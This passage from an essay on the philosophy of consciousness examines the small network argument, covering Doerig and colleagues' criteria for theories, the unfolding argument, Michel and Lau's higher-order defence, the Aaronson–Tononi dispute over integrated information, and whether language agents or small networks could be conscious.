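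They sympathise with both objections but don't want people to use X just to end discussion of AI. They think anyone who proposes an X should show that it is plausible and that the science of consciousness gives a reason to require it. One can then check which systems have it. They focus on language agents, which are programs that embed a language model in software that stores beliefs, desires and plans as sentences and uses them to choose actions. Starting with a group of simulated characters in a virtual town called Smallville, they redesign the characters on paper to have a workspace.

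One candidate for X is the ability to think, which they take to include believing, desiring, judging and wondering. They have argued elsewhere that language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories, and they doubt that a small network could plausibly be said to think. Both claims depend on how much thinking requires. In the five-unit network, unit WA stays on after the left light has gone out and keeps the limb pointing left. If a belief is any stored state that guides behaviour, WA is a belief that there is a light on the left. A more demanding account, which requires a thinker to draw new conclusions from old beliefs, excludes the five-unit network. Language agents might still qualify, because the Smallville characters ask questions about their recent experiences and store the answers.

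Agency raises the same issue. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that language agents may not be agents in some especially demanding sense, but doubt that the science of consciousness supports requiring so much. They say language agents clearly qualify in a less demanding sense. A thermostat, which acts to keep a room warm, qualifies in the least demanding sense. To exclude the thermostat but not the language agent, X would have to be something in between, such as making and revising plans. It would also have to be a capacity that someone can have without using it, since dreamers have vivid experiences while they lie almost still.

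The third candidate, having a point of view, comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Roughly, a creature has a point of view if it systematically distinguishes the changes it causes from changes that come from outside. When someone turns her head, the image on her retina sweeps sideways, but she doesn't see the room as moving. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a language agent without this ability could easily gain it by keeping a list of the changes its actions cause.

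A small network could acquire a simple version of this ability almost as easily. Suppose the limb casts a shadow that lowers the left light sensor's reading by 0.2 whenever it swings left. One extra unit stores the previous reading, and another calculates how far the reading has dropped and subtracts 0.2 if the limb has just swung left. The result is zero if the limb's shadow caused the drop. If someone dims the light by 0.5 while the limb is still, the result is 0.5, and the network has detected an outside change. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that handling one shadow isn't systematic. But then the language agent's list would also have to do more than record its own actions, and the ability might not be so easy to add.

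The hardest thing to show is that science gives a reason to require any of these. Masking experiments can't help, because the required feature is present whether or not the person sees the word. To learn that agency matters, for instance, a researcher would have to compare beings that have it with beings that don't, and already know which of them are conscious. Birch described this difficulty. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test thought and agency, they simply suppose that the science supports the requirement.

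Adding any further condition X would also make the theory less simple. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that most functionalist theories face the small model objection because they describe roles simple enough for a simple system to fill, and simplicity normally counts in a theory's favour. Among conditions in the spirit of computational functionalism, they know of several that would help to exclude small networks but none that would exclude language agents. They therefore find consciousness more plausible in language agents than in earlier workspace programs such as CMattie, which scheduled seminars by reading and sending messages. Requiring thought and agency may support that contrast if the bar is high enough. Requiring a point of view supports it less well, because the version that is trivial to add to a language agent is nearly as trivial to add to the five-unit network.

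## Theories too precise and theories too vague

Thought, agency and a point of view share a weakness as candidates for X. If the requirement is low, a handful of units meets it, and if it is high, nobody can say with confidence which animals or machines do. Doerig and colleagues found much the same pattern in theories of consciousness generally. Their 2020 article applied four criteria, including the small network argument, to thirteen theories. Several theories met the small network criterion, but mostly because nobody had stated precisely what their central mechanism was.

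### The criteria

Doerig and colleagues wanted criteria because they thought consciousness research had too many theories. Researchers have proposed dozens, from models of masking to theories based on quantum physics. They can't all be right, but experiments rarely rule one out. The camps also engage little with one another. In *Comparing theories of consciousness*, Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues (2021) searched for publications from 2010 to 2020 that mentioned the neuronal workspace theory or integrated information theory, and found that only about 7% mentioned both.

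The criterion of paradigm cases requires a theory to explain why a person is conscious of something on one occasion and not on another. Some well-known experiments can't help with that. In the rubber hand illusion, for example, people come to feel that a fake hand is their own, but they are conscious of owning a hand the whole time. The illusion may show how the brain represents the body, but not what makes a representation conscious.

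The other-systems argument requires a theory to determine which systems besides awake humans are conscious, or to give a good reason why only humans can be. Rodolfo Llinás, for example, tied consciousness to rhythmic activity in loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. A defender of his theory has to say whether an animal without a thalamus could be conscious. Doerig and colleagues also print a scan of a patient who has far less brain tissue than usual but lives a normal life. The defender can reply that the patient must have something equivalent to the usual loops, but must then specify which properties make it equivalent.

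They compare this to explaining what Microsoft Word is by pointing to its Windows code. That code is enough to run Word, but a Mac runs Word without it. Someone who had studied only the Windows code wouldn't know what to look for on another machine.

The small network criterion also faces the objection that, if tiny networks are conscious, a brain contains billions of conscious parts. The remaining argument, the unfolding argument, needs a longer explanation.

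### Unfolding a loop

For any network with loops, there is a network without loops that produces the same outputs from the same inputs, at least to any desired accuracy. Suppose a single unit adds each new input to half of its own previous value. If the inputs are 4, 2 and 1, its value goes from 4 to 4 to 3. Three units in a row can do this without a loop. The first takes the 4 and passes on half of it, the second adds 2 and passes on half of its total, and the third adds 1 and ends up with 3. A longer sequence needs a longer row, but the row can always have one unit for each input in the experiment.

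Usher and colleagues set out the premises that turn this fact into an argument about consciousness:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, such as what people report.
2. Every network with loops has a loopless counterpart with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart unless it looks inside them.
4. Researchers can't treat brain measurements as signs of consciousness from the start, because they are still trying to find out which brain processes matter.

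Imagine that a surgeon replaces part of someone's visual cortex with a loopless equivalent. The patient presses the same buttons as before and reports seeing the same things. If a theorist who ties visual consciousness to loops accepts that the patient still sees, her theory is false. If she denies it, no experiment that relies on reports could support her theory. Doerig and colleagues argue that, on integrated information theory, a system could even report seeing a cat while it experienced the smell of ham.

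The small networks are meant to show that loops aren't enough for consciousness, and the unfolding argument is meant to show that researchers can explain the evidence without them. Herzog seems to have shifted a little, since in 2007 he and his co-authors called recurrence "trivially necessary". That claim is compatible with the unfolding argument if loops are necessary only in practice. A brain whose cells lose a signal within milliseconds needs loops to hold it, even if an enormous machine without loops could do the same job.

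Usher and colleagues object that the unfolding argument proves too much, because different algorithms can produce the same behaviour just as different wirings can. Block imagined a robot, now known as Blockhead, that talks like a person by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. A table could also replace the five-unit workspace. If each light has ten levels of brightness, there are 100 combinations at each step, and a table covering seven steps needs 10^14 rows. It would move the limb exactly as the network does, although nothing in it competes or ignites. By the same reasoning, global workspace theory would also be either false or untestable.

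The argument's proponents have answered, in a passage that Usher and colleagues quote, that a lookup table also has a global workspace if the workspace is defined functionally. This concedes a lot, because the table and the network share little besides their behaviour. On this definition, the theory is hard to distinguish from behaviourism, the view that mental states are just dispositions to behave, which functionalists rejected. The small network argument doesn't have this problem, because critics who use it look inside the network for the mechanism.

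### Thirteen theories

The table gives the main challenge that Doerig and colleagues identify for each theory. They offer these verdicts as their own interpretation and don't think anyone should discard a theory for failing a criterion.

| Theory | What consciousness depends on | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Darwinism | groups of neurons that fire together and bind features into one percept | paradigm cases |
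| Orchestrated objective reduction | quantum events in tiny tubes inside cells | paradigm cases |
| Integrated information theory | irreducible cause-effect structure | unfolding and small networks |
| Recurrent processing theory | signals that return to earlier stages | unfolding and small networks |
| Global workspace theory | broadcast | small networks |
| Adaptive resonance theory | neurons that keep each other active | small networks |
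| Higher-order theories | representing one's own mental states | small networks or other systems, depending on the reading |
| Predictive processing | predicting one's sensory input | small networks or other systems, depending on the reading |
| Attention schema theory | modelling one's own attention | other systems |
| Sensorimotor theory | mastering how sensations change with movement | other systems |
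| Antonio Damasio's theory of the self | links between a representation of the body and other representations | other systems |
| Thalamocortical loops | rhythms in loops between thalamus and cortex | other systems |
| NMDA theory | one type of synapse | other systems |

Small networks are a problem for integrated information, recurrent processing, global workspace and adaptive resonance theories under any interpretation. Whether they are a problem for higher-order theories and predictive processing depends on the interpretation. Predictive processing, for example, is the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and that people experience what it predicts. If the mechanism is the kind of simple predictive network that modellers have already built, a few neurons can implement it. If it is whatever the human brain does when it predicts, nobody knows which part of that process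 matters for consciousness.

Two of the verdicts differ from those of 2007. Herzog and colleagues had used a thermostat as a counterexample to the sensorimotor theory, but in 2020 Doerig and colleagues said that sensorimotor loops seem too complex for the small network argument to apply. The theory would imply that a thermostat is conscious only if the theorist defined those loops very simply. The later verdict seems fairer to O'Regan and Noë, who had required more than a loop from the beginning.

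The other change concerns the NMDA theory. In 2007, Herzog and colleagues put it among the theories to which similar considerations applied. In 2020, it is among the theories that have trouble with other systems. This is strange, because if consciousness required this synapse and nothing else, one could settle the case of a bee, a newborn or a machine by checking for the synapse. The complaint must be that nobody has explained why this molecule should matter. Two neurons joined by the synapse would also still meet the theory's condition for consciousness.

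### Why exact mechanisms tend to be small

Doerig and colleagues conclude that a theorist who equates consciousness with an exact mechanism is on a "slippery slope" towards the small network argument or the unfolding argument. A theorist who leaves the mechanism vague avoids both arguments but can't make detailed predictions or say which other systems are conscious.

Exact mechanisms tend to fit into a few units because the easiest way to state a mechanism exactly is to describe only the relations between its parts ("these compete, and the winner sends its signal to the others"). Such relations don't fix how many parts there are or how much each one can do. Modellers also look for the simplest model that reproduces a result, and the six-neuron model of binocular rivalry is a good model partly because it is so small. The precision and simplicity that scientists usually want in a model therefore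 tend to produce theories that small networks can satisfy.

Vagueness is a disadvantage even when a theory is not being applied to bees. Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist, points out in *Consciousness* that Bayesian reasoning favours theories that make sharp predictions. Suppose one theory gives a 90% chance that masked words will leave a certain brain area silent, while a looser theory gives 50%. If the area stays silent, the odds shift towards the sharp theory by 9 to 5. If it responds, they shift towards the loose theory by 5 to 1. Because the loose theory fits either result equally well, it can gain only when the sharp theory's prediction fails.

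A condition can be both exact and hard to meet, so the dilemma isn't a logical one. Beating a chess grandmaster is a fairly exact condition, and no network of ten neurons could do it. The NMDA theory also states an exact condition, but Doerig and colleagues judge that it fails on other systems. They claim only that theories with two readings "may be unable" to avoid both problems. A theorist could prove them wrong by stating a condition that is exact, demanding and believable as an account of consciousness.

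### Two readings of a higher-order thought

Higher-order theories are the clearest test, because everything in them depends on what counts as a representation of one's own mental state.

On a loose reading, a higher-order state is any second stage of computation that works on the result of a first. Doerig and colleagues point out that every two-stage computer program would then be conscious. For example, a program that adds up a shopping bill and then checks whether the total is over £50 has a second state that is, in a weak sense, about the first.

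On a demanding reading, a higher-order thought is a thought in the everyday sense. The shopping program plainly has none. But the theorist hasn't explained what makes something a thought, so she can't say whether a dog or a newborn has higher-order thoughts. Doerig and colleagues expect readings in between to face a mix of the two problems.

### Perceptual reality monitoring

Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, a short commentary from around 2021, reply that neither problem is serious. They are sympathetic to most of what Doerig and colleagues say, including that there are too many theories. They defend both Rosenthal's higher-order theory and Lau's own, perceptual reality monitoring.

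They say a few nodes arranged in a hierarchy wouldn't meet the requirements of Rosenthal's theory. The higher-order state must be thought-like and able to represent things conceptually, though it needn't itself be conscious. They doubt that small networks have "genuine conceptual capacities" or anything like a language of thought, Jerry Fodor's term for inner symbols that combine as words do in sentences.

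Michel and Lau admit that this depends on one's theory of concepts, and the choice of theory matters a great deal. If having the concept of a tomato means responding to tomatoes and not to other things, the tomato neuron in the seven-neuron network has it. Fodor also required that concepts recombine, so that anyone who can think that Ann is chasing Bob can also think that Bob is chasing Ann. Four units can do that, with one for each person as the chaser and one for each as the chased. But they can't recombine thousands of concepts that nobody wired together in advance. So Rosenthal's theory probably escapes the small network argument, but only if "conceptual" requires recombining a wide range of concepts, and Michel and Lau don't say how wide.

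Their defence of Lau's theory is more detailed. Activity in the visual system doesn't always come from the eyes, since people also imagine things, and neurons fire at random. On Lau's theory, a person consciously sees a word when a monitoring mechanism takes the activity to be a reliable sign of something out there. Michel and Lau give the mechanism three requirements:

1. It distinguishes sensory activity that the system generated itself from activity that something outside triggered.
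2. It distinguishes meaningful signals from noise.
3. It sends its verdicts to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions.

They call the task in the first requirement "fairly challenging", and in a human brain it surely is, because imagery and perception use many of the same neurons. For a network that can only see or imagine one light, though, six units are enough to meet the first two requirements in some form:

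- S is the sensor. Its value is 1 if the light is on, plus 1 if the network is imagining the light, plus 1 if there is a random flicker.
- M is on while the network is imagining the light.
- D is on if S − M is more than 0.5.
- D1 and D2 store the last two values of D.
- R, the monitor's verdict, is on if D, D1 and D2 are all on.

If the network only imagines the light, S and M are both 1, so D stays off. A flicker turns D on for a single step, but R stays off. If the light shines for three steps, R comes on, whether or not the network is also imagining a light. Three flickers in a row would turn R on by mistake, but human monitoring makes mistakes too.

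Only the third requirement, generality, is left to exclude small networks. R could easily switch on a memory unit that records the light and a motor unit that points at it, so the network would store information about the world and act on it.

The word "general" is vague, but it still excludes the small network. Vague words can have clear cases, and a man with three hairs is bald even though nobody can say how many hairs would make him not bald. A system that knows about one light has no general capacity for belief on any sensible reading, so Michel and Lau are right that the small network argument fails against their theory as they state it.

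The other-systems argument is harder for them. A honeybee learns which colours and scents go with nectar and uses this to choose between flowers. That may or may not be general enough. "General" can't mean completely general, because people don't use everything they know in every decision, so they would fail too.

Michel and Lau say that any system with the right monitoring would in principle be conscious. But the only example they describe is an AI that performs exactly like a human being and is known to use the same algorithms, and even then they say only that "perhaps many of us" would accept that it was conscious. That example doesn't help us decide whether bees are conscious. They add that the mechanism would have to keep pace with a brain in real time, that not every material could support it (Swiss cheese couldn't), and that an efficient version might end up so brain-like as to be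 essentially biological. They don't insist that conscious AI is possible. Each of these cautions may be sensible, but together they make it less clear which systems the theory covers.

It's also doubtful that the monitor's function requires it to feed a general system. Michel and Lau say that it must feed a system for belief and decision because otherwise it wouldn't be doing its job. This is reasonable, because there is no point in sorting the real from the imagined if nothing uses the result. But a frog can use the result to decide whether to snap at a fly, so the job requires only some system that uses it. The added requirement that the system be general excludes the six units.

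Other theorists could add the same requirement. If a workspace theorist required the broadcast to reach a general system for belief and decision, the five-unit workspace would not count as conscious either. The requirement keeps small networks from counting as conscious under perceptual reality monitoring, but it gives no reason to prefer that theory to its rivals.

### The remark about AI

Michel and Lau wrote that no AI system of the time, large or small, had this combination of abilities. Their claim about general reasoning is out of date. By late 2026, AI models could solve open problems in mathematics and finish software projects that take a skilled person days. It would be hard to define general reasoning so that people have it and these models don't.

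Skill at reasoning doesn't show whether any of them also monitors reality in Lau's sense. Language models mostly work with text, and the software around them usually marks which words came from the user and which from the model. The model therefore seldom has to work out where its activity came from using only the activity itself, as the brain does. A better candidate would be a robot that used one visual network both to see and to imagine, with a monitor to tell the two apart.

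Michel and Lau's remark may therefore still be true of the whole combination, but it is less reassuring than when they made it, because general reasoning then looked like the difficult part. If an engineer now connected a reality monitor, which needn't be very large, to a system that already reasons generally, all three requirements would seem to be met. Michel and Lau would then have to accept that the system was conscious or rely on their suggestion that the hardware must be brain-like.

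### Which other theories should have failed

Michel and Lau end by asking why the small network argument shouldn't also apply to adaptive resonance theory, attention schema theory and the sensorimotor theory, since fairly simple networks and agents could surely perform, to some degree, the functions these theories describe.

In the published article, Doerig and colleagues apply the small network argument to adaptive resonance theory. They say that even a hierarchy of resonances would need fewer than a hundred neurons. They also ask how conscious resonant states differ from unconscious ones, a question Grossberg had left open.

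Whether a tiny network could satisfy attention schema theory is a better question. On Graziano's theory, the brain models attention as an ethereal inner "something extra" because it has no access to the physical processes that direct attention. Doerig and colleagues expected such a model to be too complex for a tiny network. But the model makes attention seem ethereal by omitting physical detail, which requires no extra neurons. One could add a sixth unit to the five-unit workspace that is on whenever either light is in the workspace. It would represent that the network was attending to something, but nothing about thresholds or competition.

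Graziano could say that a real attention schema also has to predict where attention will go next and help control it. That would take more units, though probably not many for two lights, and he would have to say how much prediction is enough. Doerig and colleagues accept that a simple computational version of Graziano's theory or the sensorimotor theory might face the small network argument. That puts both theories in much the same position as the higher-order ones, so Michel and Lau's objection to the grouping is fair.

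They also ask why the unfolding argument doesn't apply to the thalamocortical and NMDA theories. Would the tissue these theories describe still be conscious if someone isolated it from the rest of the brain? This is a question about small networks, because the isolated tissue would have the required feature and little else.

### How the criteria fared

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2021), in *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'*, reported a consensus that a theory must allow for an unconscious alternative, a requirement central to the criterion of paradigm cases. They acknowledged that the other criteria were controversial and said the most heated debate was over first-person data, meaning information about experience that is not available in anyone's reports.

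Usher and colleagues defend the use of first-person evidence. A researcher who shows a clear picture to an attentive, wide-awake person can infer, without asking, that the person sees it, because she knows that she would see it herself. They add that the inference is only as good as the similarity between the researcher and the person. Nobody can put herself in the place of two neurons in a dish, so neither first-person evidence nor a report can confirm that the neurons are unconscious.

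Another of the commentaries, *The hard problem makes the easy problems hard* (2021), argues against setting aside the hard problem, the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. It argues that a policy of "shut up and measure" isn't feasible for consciousness. Some support for this comes from Doerig and colleagues, who said they would leave the hard problem aside but later wrote that asking whether a small system with a given mechanism is conscious is "nothing other than the hard problem". At least one of their four criteria therefore depends on the question they wanted to avoid.

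Del Pin and colleagues recommend comparing theories by finding cases where two of them predict different results. The aim is to show which theories predict correctly and where the others could improve, not to dismiss a theory that does worse. In their own experiment, people looked at a complex scene and then received a cue, either a picture or a word, to the item they had to report. If people see only fragments of a scene and reconstruct the rest, as one extension of workspace theory implies, a picture should help them more than a word. If they see the scene as a whole, as recurrent processing theory implies, the type of cue shouldn't matter. The type of cue made no difference, although they list several ways in which this result could mislead. Experiments like this don't require anyone to judge whether a tiny network is conscious, but they can't show whether one is, because both theories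 could be equally wrong about everything except people.

### Exact and demanding at once

McFadden claims that his theory meets the small network criterion with a threshold taken from physics. He places consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field, which is a minority view. Information in the field is conscious in a way that a person can report only if it influences the neurons that control movement. According to *Consciousness*, a field must change by about 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre to affect how neurons fire, and a change that large requires thousands or millions of aligned neurons firing together. A few neurons would usually produce a field far too weak to have this effect.

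This is a better size requirement than a minimum of a million neurons, because it follows from what the field has to do. But it sets a minimum field strength, not a minimum number of neurons. An engineer could connect one neuron to an amplifier and a pair of electrodes, so that whenever the neuron fired, the electrodes produced a field strong enough to affect a second neuron that moves a limb. Generalised seizures are also a problem, because synchronous firing produces strong fields while the person is unconscious.

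McFadden also requires the field to carry integrated information rich enough to amount to a thought. This rules out the amplified neuron, since a single bit can't be much of a thought. But he doesn't say how many bits a thought needs, so this requirement is vague, and the precise part of the theory is too easy to meet without it.

Lau's theory has the same structure. Its first two requirements are precise enough to build, and a small network can meet them. The third is demanding but vague about the cases people most want to know about. A theorist could make it exact by choosing a number, for example by requiring a system to apply its verdicts to a hundred kinds of object in twenty kinds of decision. No small network would pass, and researchers could test whether a bee does. But the theorist would have no reason to choose a hundred over fifty unless the number followed from the mechanism or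 from evidence about which creatures are conscious.

She could avoid choosing a number if consciousness came in degrees, which Doerig and colleagues treat as an open question. A bee would then be slightly conscious and a person much more so, depending on how widely each could use its judgments about what is real. The drawback is that the six-unit monitor would also be very slightly conscious once it was connected to a memory and a limb.

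## Whether small networks might be conscious

Implying that a network of six units is conscious is a drawback for a theory only if such a network can't have any experience at all. The small network argument has depended on this kind of judgement since 2007, when Herzog and colleagues relied on people's reluctance to call such networks conscious. Most people probably share that reluctance, but it isn't evidence that the networks lack experience.

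### Grounds for the judgement

*Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), by Giulio Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, reviews the usual ways of telling whether someone is conscious. These are little help with small networks. People can describe their experiences, and many animals behave in ways that suggest they have some. If a patient can't respond, doctors can look for signs in the brain, such as the P300, an electrical wave that follows an unexpected stimulus. Two neurons connected in a loop can't speak, hardly behave and produce no P300. But some brain-damaged patients who can communicate don't produce one either, so a missing sign doesn't prove that experience is missing, even in people.

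The brain's own circuits look like better evidence that small networks are unconscious, but they don't settle the question. Signals run in loops from the cortex to deeper structures and back, and according to Tononi and Koch, the activity in those loops doesn't contribute directly to experience. If a large loop inside a conscious person is unconscious, it seems safe to assume that two neurons in a dish are too. But this finding concerns only the person's experience. Researchers can't tell whether the loop has a faint experience of its own that the person doesn't know about.

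Another reason to doubt that small networks are conscious is that they barely resemble the clear cases of consciousness. Those are all animals that perceive, remember and act, and two neurons do almost none of this. This is a fair reason to think it unlikely that two neurons experience anything, but it is weaker than it looks. People recognise the clear cases partly by how much the animals resemble humans, and would not have found very simple conscious things that way even if they existed.

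Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that two looped neurons have any experience can't consistently give more than a 1% chance to the theory that recurrence is sufficient for consciousness in every system, because the neurons are conscious if that theory is true. For the same reason, someone who gives the theory a 50% chance has to give the neurons at least a 50% chance. A person who starts with 50% for the theory and 1% for the neurons must change one of the numbers, but the small network argument gives her no reason to change one rather than the other.

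### A simple system with an enormous phi

In 2014, two scientists argued publicly about how far to trust such judgements. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried to refute integrated information theory by describing a simple system with an enormous phi in a blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*.

He used a simplified definition of phi. To calculate it, one splits a system into two parts, A and B, sets A's state at random, and measures in bits how uncertain this makes B's next state. One then does the same from B to A and adds the results. Phi is the total for the split whose total is lowest after adjusting for the size of the smaller part. Two neurons that each copy the other's last state have a phi of 2 bits, because setting either one at random makes the other's next state completely uncertain, which contributes 1 bit.

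Aaronson's system stores a list of whole numbers and, at each step, replaces it with the values of a polynomial whose coefficients are the old numbers. If the old numbers are 2, 3 and 1, the polynomial is 2 + 3x + x², and its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 12 and 20. Changing the 3 to a 4 changes all three values, to 7, 14 and 23. Every value depends on every coefficient, so the list can't be split into independent parts. Aaronson works with remainders after division by a large prime, p, which keeps the numbers within a fixed range. He also records each value twice, because otherwise phi isn't uniquely defined.

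A list of n such numbers can hold n × log₂p bits, and the system's phi is half that. With 10^14 numbers, which Aaronson thought existing computers could handle, phi would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain. Yet the system only does the kind of arithmetic that DVD players use to correct errors. He concluded that a large phi can't be sufficient for consciousness.

Aaronson's argument differs somewhat from the small network argument because his system is simple but huge. He wrote that it "would be fine" for a theory to imply that such systems are slightly conscious. He objected to integrated information theory because it implies that some of them are far more conscious than people.

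Tononi sent Aaronson a fourteen-page reply, which Aaronson quoted and answered in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the result and offered an even simpler example, a large square grid of XOR gates, which switch on when exactly one of their two inputs is on. According to his theory, the grid is conscious. Its phi is roughly the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates give a phi of about a thousand, and phi grows without limit as the grid gets bigger.

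In integrated information theory, phi stays small for gates in a single row, however long the row is. This supports Herzog and colleagues' claim that a row of ten billion neurons is hardly better than a row of three. But if the same ten billion neurons were arranged in a square, phi would be much larger.

### Intuitions and facts

Tononi thought common sense was a poor way to judge theories, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He wanted to test them mainly against empirical facts "and not intuitions". For example, our consciousness depends on the cortex but hardly on the cerebellum, and it fades in dreamless sleep and in some seizures.

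Aaronson replied that if someone built a thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice, people would say the thermometer was broken, because part of what "hot" means is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Physicists later defined temperature by the motion of molecules. Their definition can surprise us in unfamiliar cases, but it had to get boiling water and ice right first. Aaronson thinks "consciousness" also gets its meaning from clear cases. Awake people are conscious, while rocks, walls and Microsoft Word are not. A good theory could teach us something about difficult cases, such as fish, fetuses and coma patients.

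This is a better defence of the intuition than reluctance, because it explains why an intuition could count against a theory at all. It works best when a theory reverses the order of clear cases, for example by implying that a grid of logic gates is more conscious than a person. It applies less clearly to two neurons connected in a loop, which have a tiny phi. The theory might be right about them, just as a thermometer could be right to show ice well above absolute zero even if people had always thought that ice contained no heat.

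Adam McKenty, a reader of the blog, pointed out another difference. People can feel heat in all kinds of objects, but each of us can feel consciousness only in our own case. He asked readers to imagine that people could feel heat only from an electric kettle. They would notice that the kettle is hot only when it is plugged in and switched on, and might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug. Aaronson agreed, but answered that he was really concerned with the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. That concedes a lot, because the dispute is about whether two neurons lack experience, and nobody doubts that they lack the signs.

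Aaronson's strongest point concerns the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, compared with the cortex's 16 billion. The cerebellum seems poorly suited to integrating information, which Tononi counted as a success for his theory. But perhaps the cerebellum has a rich consciousness that surgeons destroy, without anyone noticing, when they remove it. Tononi can't dismiss this possibility as absurd if he doesn't let others reject the conscious grid for the same reason.

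Another reader, Matt, defended Tononi by arguing that the evidence shows the cerebellum isn't part of *our* consciousness, and that the theory is supposed to predict which parts of the brain are. Aaronson answered that the cerebellum's low phi supports the theory only if we can infer that the cerebellum has no consciousness at all.

Matt seems to be right about this. If a theory correctly predicts which parts of the brain a person's experience depends on, that is evidence for the theory, whatever else may be going on in the cerebellum. But it is evidence only for what the theory claims about people, so it doesn't support the claim about the grid.

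Tononi also tried to make the grid's experience seem less strange. Someone who stares at a blank wall is aware of a great deal of structure, since each point is left or right of others, above or below them, and near or far from them. He argued that some physical mechanism must produce these relations, and that a grid has the right causal structure to do so. Aaronson replied that a wall may feel nothing, even though seeing one is an experience. He added that a rope also looks structured, yet on Tononi's theory gates strung along a rope have almost no consciousness.

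The rope is a reasonable objection to the argument from staring. Tononi's colleagues have since developed the idea, and according to Albantakis they can now match the relations in a grid's cause-effect structure to the relations people experience in space. This may turn out to be a good account of why space looks as it does to a person with grid-like circuits in the cortex. Saying that a grid on a circuit board sees space too would still be a further step.

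### No data in either direction

Doerig and colleagues take the phrase "paradigm case" from Aaronson but use it for experiments such as masking. They say that small networks have no paradigm cases. Nobody can show two neurons a word and find out whether they saw it. So if a theorist holds that only some small networks are conscious, no data could show that she has drawn the line in the right place. They conclude that the line is arbitrary unless she has a principled argument for it.

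The same lack of data undermines Herzog's 2007 premise that small networks are unconscious. If no experiment could show that two neurons are conscious, none could show that they are unconscious either. Critics who cite the missing data against people who accept conscious networks therefore can't assume that the networks are unconscious.

The 2020 version of the argument partly avoids this problem because it gives the theorist a choice. If she denies that the small network is conscious, her condition isn't sufficient for consciousness. If she accepts that it is, she has to justify her answer, including where she draws the line between conscious and unconscious systems. Doerig and colleagues don't need to know whether the network is conscious in either case. But their conclusion is weaker, since the theory now has an unsupported implication instead of a false one.

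Someone who accepts that some small networks are conscious may reply that every scientific theory goes beyond its data. Tononi and Koch propose to test their theory first on people, then on monkeys trained to give similar reports, and only then to extend it to newborns, unfamiliar animals and machines. They already have some evidence from people. When researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex of a conscious person, the electrical response spreads widely in a complex pattern. In deep sleep, under anaesthesia and after some brain injuries, the response stays local or becomes stereotyped. An index of this complexity was high in every conscious person tested by 2015, and it fell clearly whenever people lost consciousness.

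Results like these support extending the theory to patients who can't speak, since their brains resemble those of people who can. This reasoning doesn't extend to two neurons. Workspace theory can fit the same evidence without implying that two neurons are conscious, because they have no workspace, so the human evidence can't settle whether they are.

Astronomers face a similar problem when they apply laws measured on Earth to distant stars, but they can check their predictions against the stars' light. Aaronson (2019), in the slides for his talk *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, notes that there is no independent "consciousness-meter" to calibrate a theory's predictions. Without one, a theorist who thinks her condition is sufficient in every system has to argue that nothing else in the human brain is needed for consciousness, not just that nobody has proved her wrong.

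### Theorists who accept the conclusion

Herzog and colleagues expected some theorists to accept that their small networks are conscious to a very small degree, and cited Lamme's 2006 article as an example. They called this position a kind of panpsychism, which Doerig and colleagues describe as the view that all or most systems are conscious to some degree.

The label fits loosely, because a theory can imply that very small things are conscious without implying that everything is. Tononi and Koch say that neither a grain of sand nor a dune has experience, because adding up things with zero phi still gives zero. Under integrated information theory, networks without loops have no experience either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the simplest thing that can be conscious on this theory is a pair of elements that affect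 each other.

Tononi and Koch describe a light detector made of a sensor and a memory element. They admit that it is nearly impossible to imagine what it would feel like to be one. Part of a person's experience of light is that it isn't a colour, a shape or a sound. The detector can't make any of those distinctions, so its experience would amount to "this rather than not this". They compare this experience with matter one degree above absolute zero, which still contains some heat but is practically as cold as matter can get.

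The conclusion that a small network is conscious is easier to accept if its experience would be very slight. We wouldn't expect to notice any sign of such slight experience, which would explain why the network seems unconscious. But a network with no experience would look exactly the same, so this explanation isn't evidence that the experience exists.

Albantakis develops and defends integrated information theory, but she means her argument to apply to every complete theory of consciousness. Some systems will be the simplest that meet a theory's conditions, and the theorist must accept that those systems are conscious. On this view, it is normal for a complete theory to imply that some small networks are conscious.

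Every complete theory does have a simplest conscious system, but that system can still be complex. If consciousness required everything a bee's brain can do, the minimum might be hundreds of thousands of units, and few people would find that absurd. The argument leads to two neurons only if the theory's condition for consciousness is one that two neurons can meet. Albantakis also says researchers can't check whether a toy network is conscious and can validate theories only through the experience of healthy adults who can report it.

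Another response is to question what people have that the networks supposedly lack. According to illusionists, as Doerig and colleagues describe them, people are wrong to think they have a special non-physical property called consciousness, and the task is to explain why they think so. Graziano's attention schema theory is a view of this kind. Two looped neurons have no model of their own attention, so the intuition that they lack something is correct, but what they lack is a way of representing themselves. This removes the mystery about the neurons' hidden experience, but only for people who can accept the same account of their own experience.

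### Connecting two networks

Herzog and colleagues raised a puzzle for anyone who accepts that small networks can be conscious. If two separate systems of three neurons, each with its own consciousness, were connected, the result could be one consciousness. There could also still be two, as researchers have suggested for patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. Or new groups of neurons might form, each with its own consciousness.

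If recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, adding connections quickly increases the number of conscious systems, even when the number of neurons stays the same. Suppose there are two systems of three neurons, and every neuron has two-way connections with the other two in its system. Each system then contains four recurrent groups, the three pairs and the trio, so there are eight in total. One two-way connection between the systems creates 16 more groups that span both, which brings the total to 24. If all six neurons have two-way connections with one another, there are 57 groups. On a strict reading of the theory, every one of them is conscious.

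A defender of recurrence could say that only the largest connected group counts as conscious. But then even one weak connection would turn two minds into one, and almost all the loops in a person's nervous system would belong to the same group, including those that seem to contribute nothing to experience. She could require strong connections, but would then need to say how strong and why.

### Billions of conscious parts

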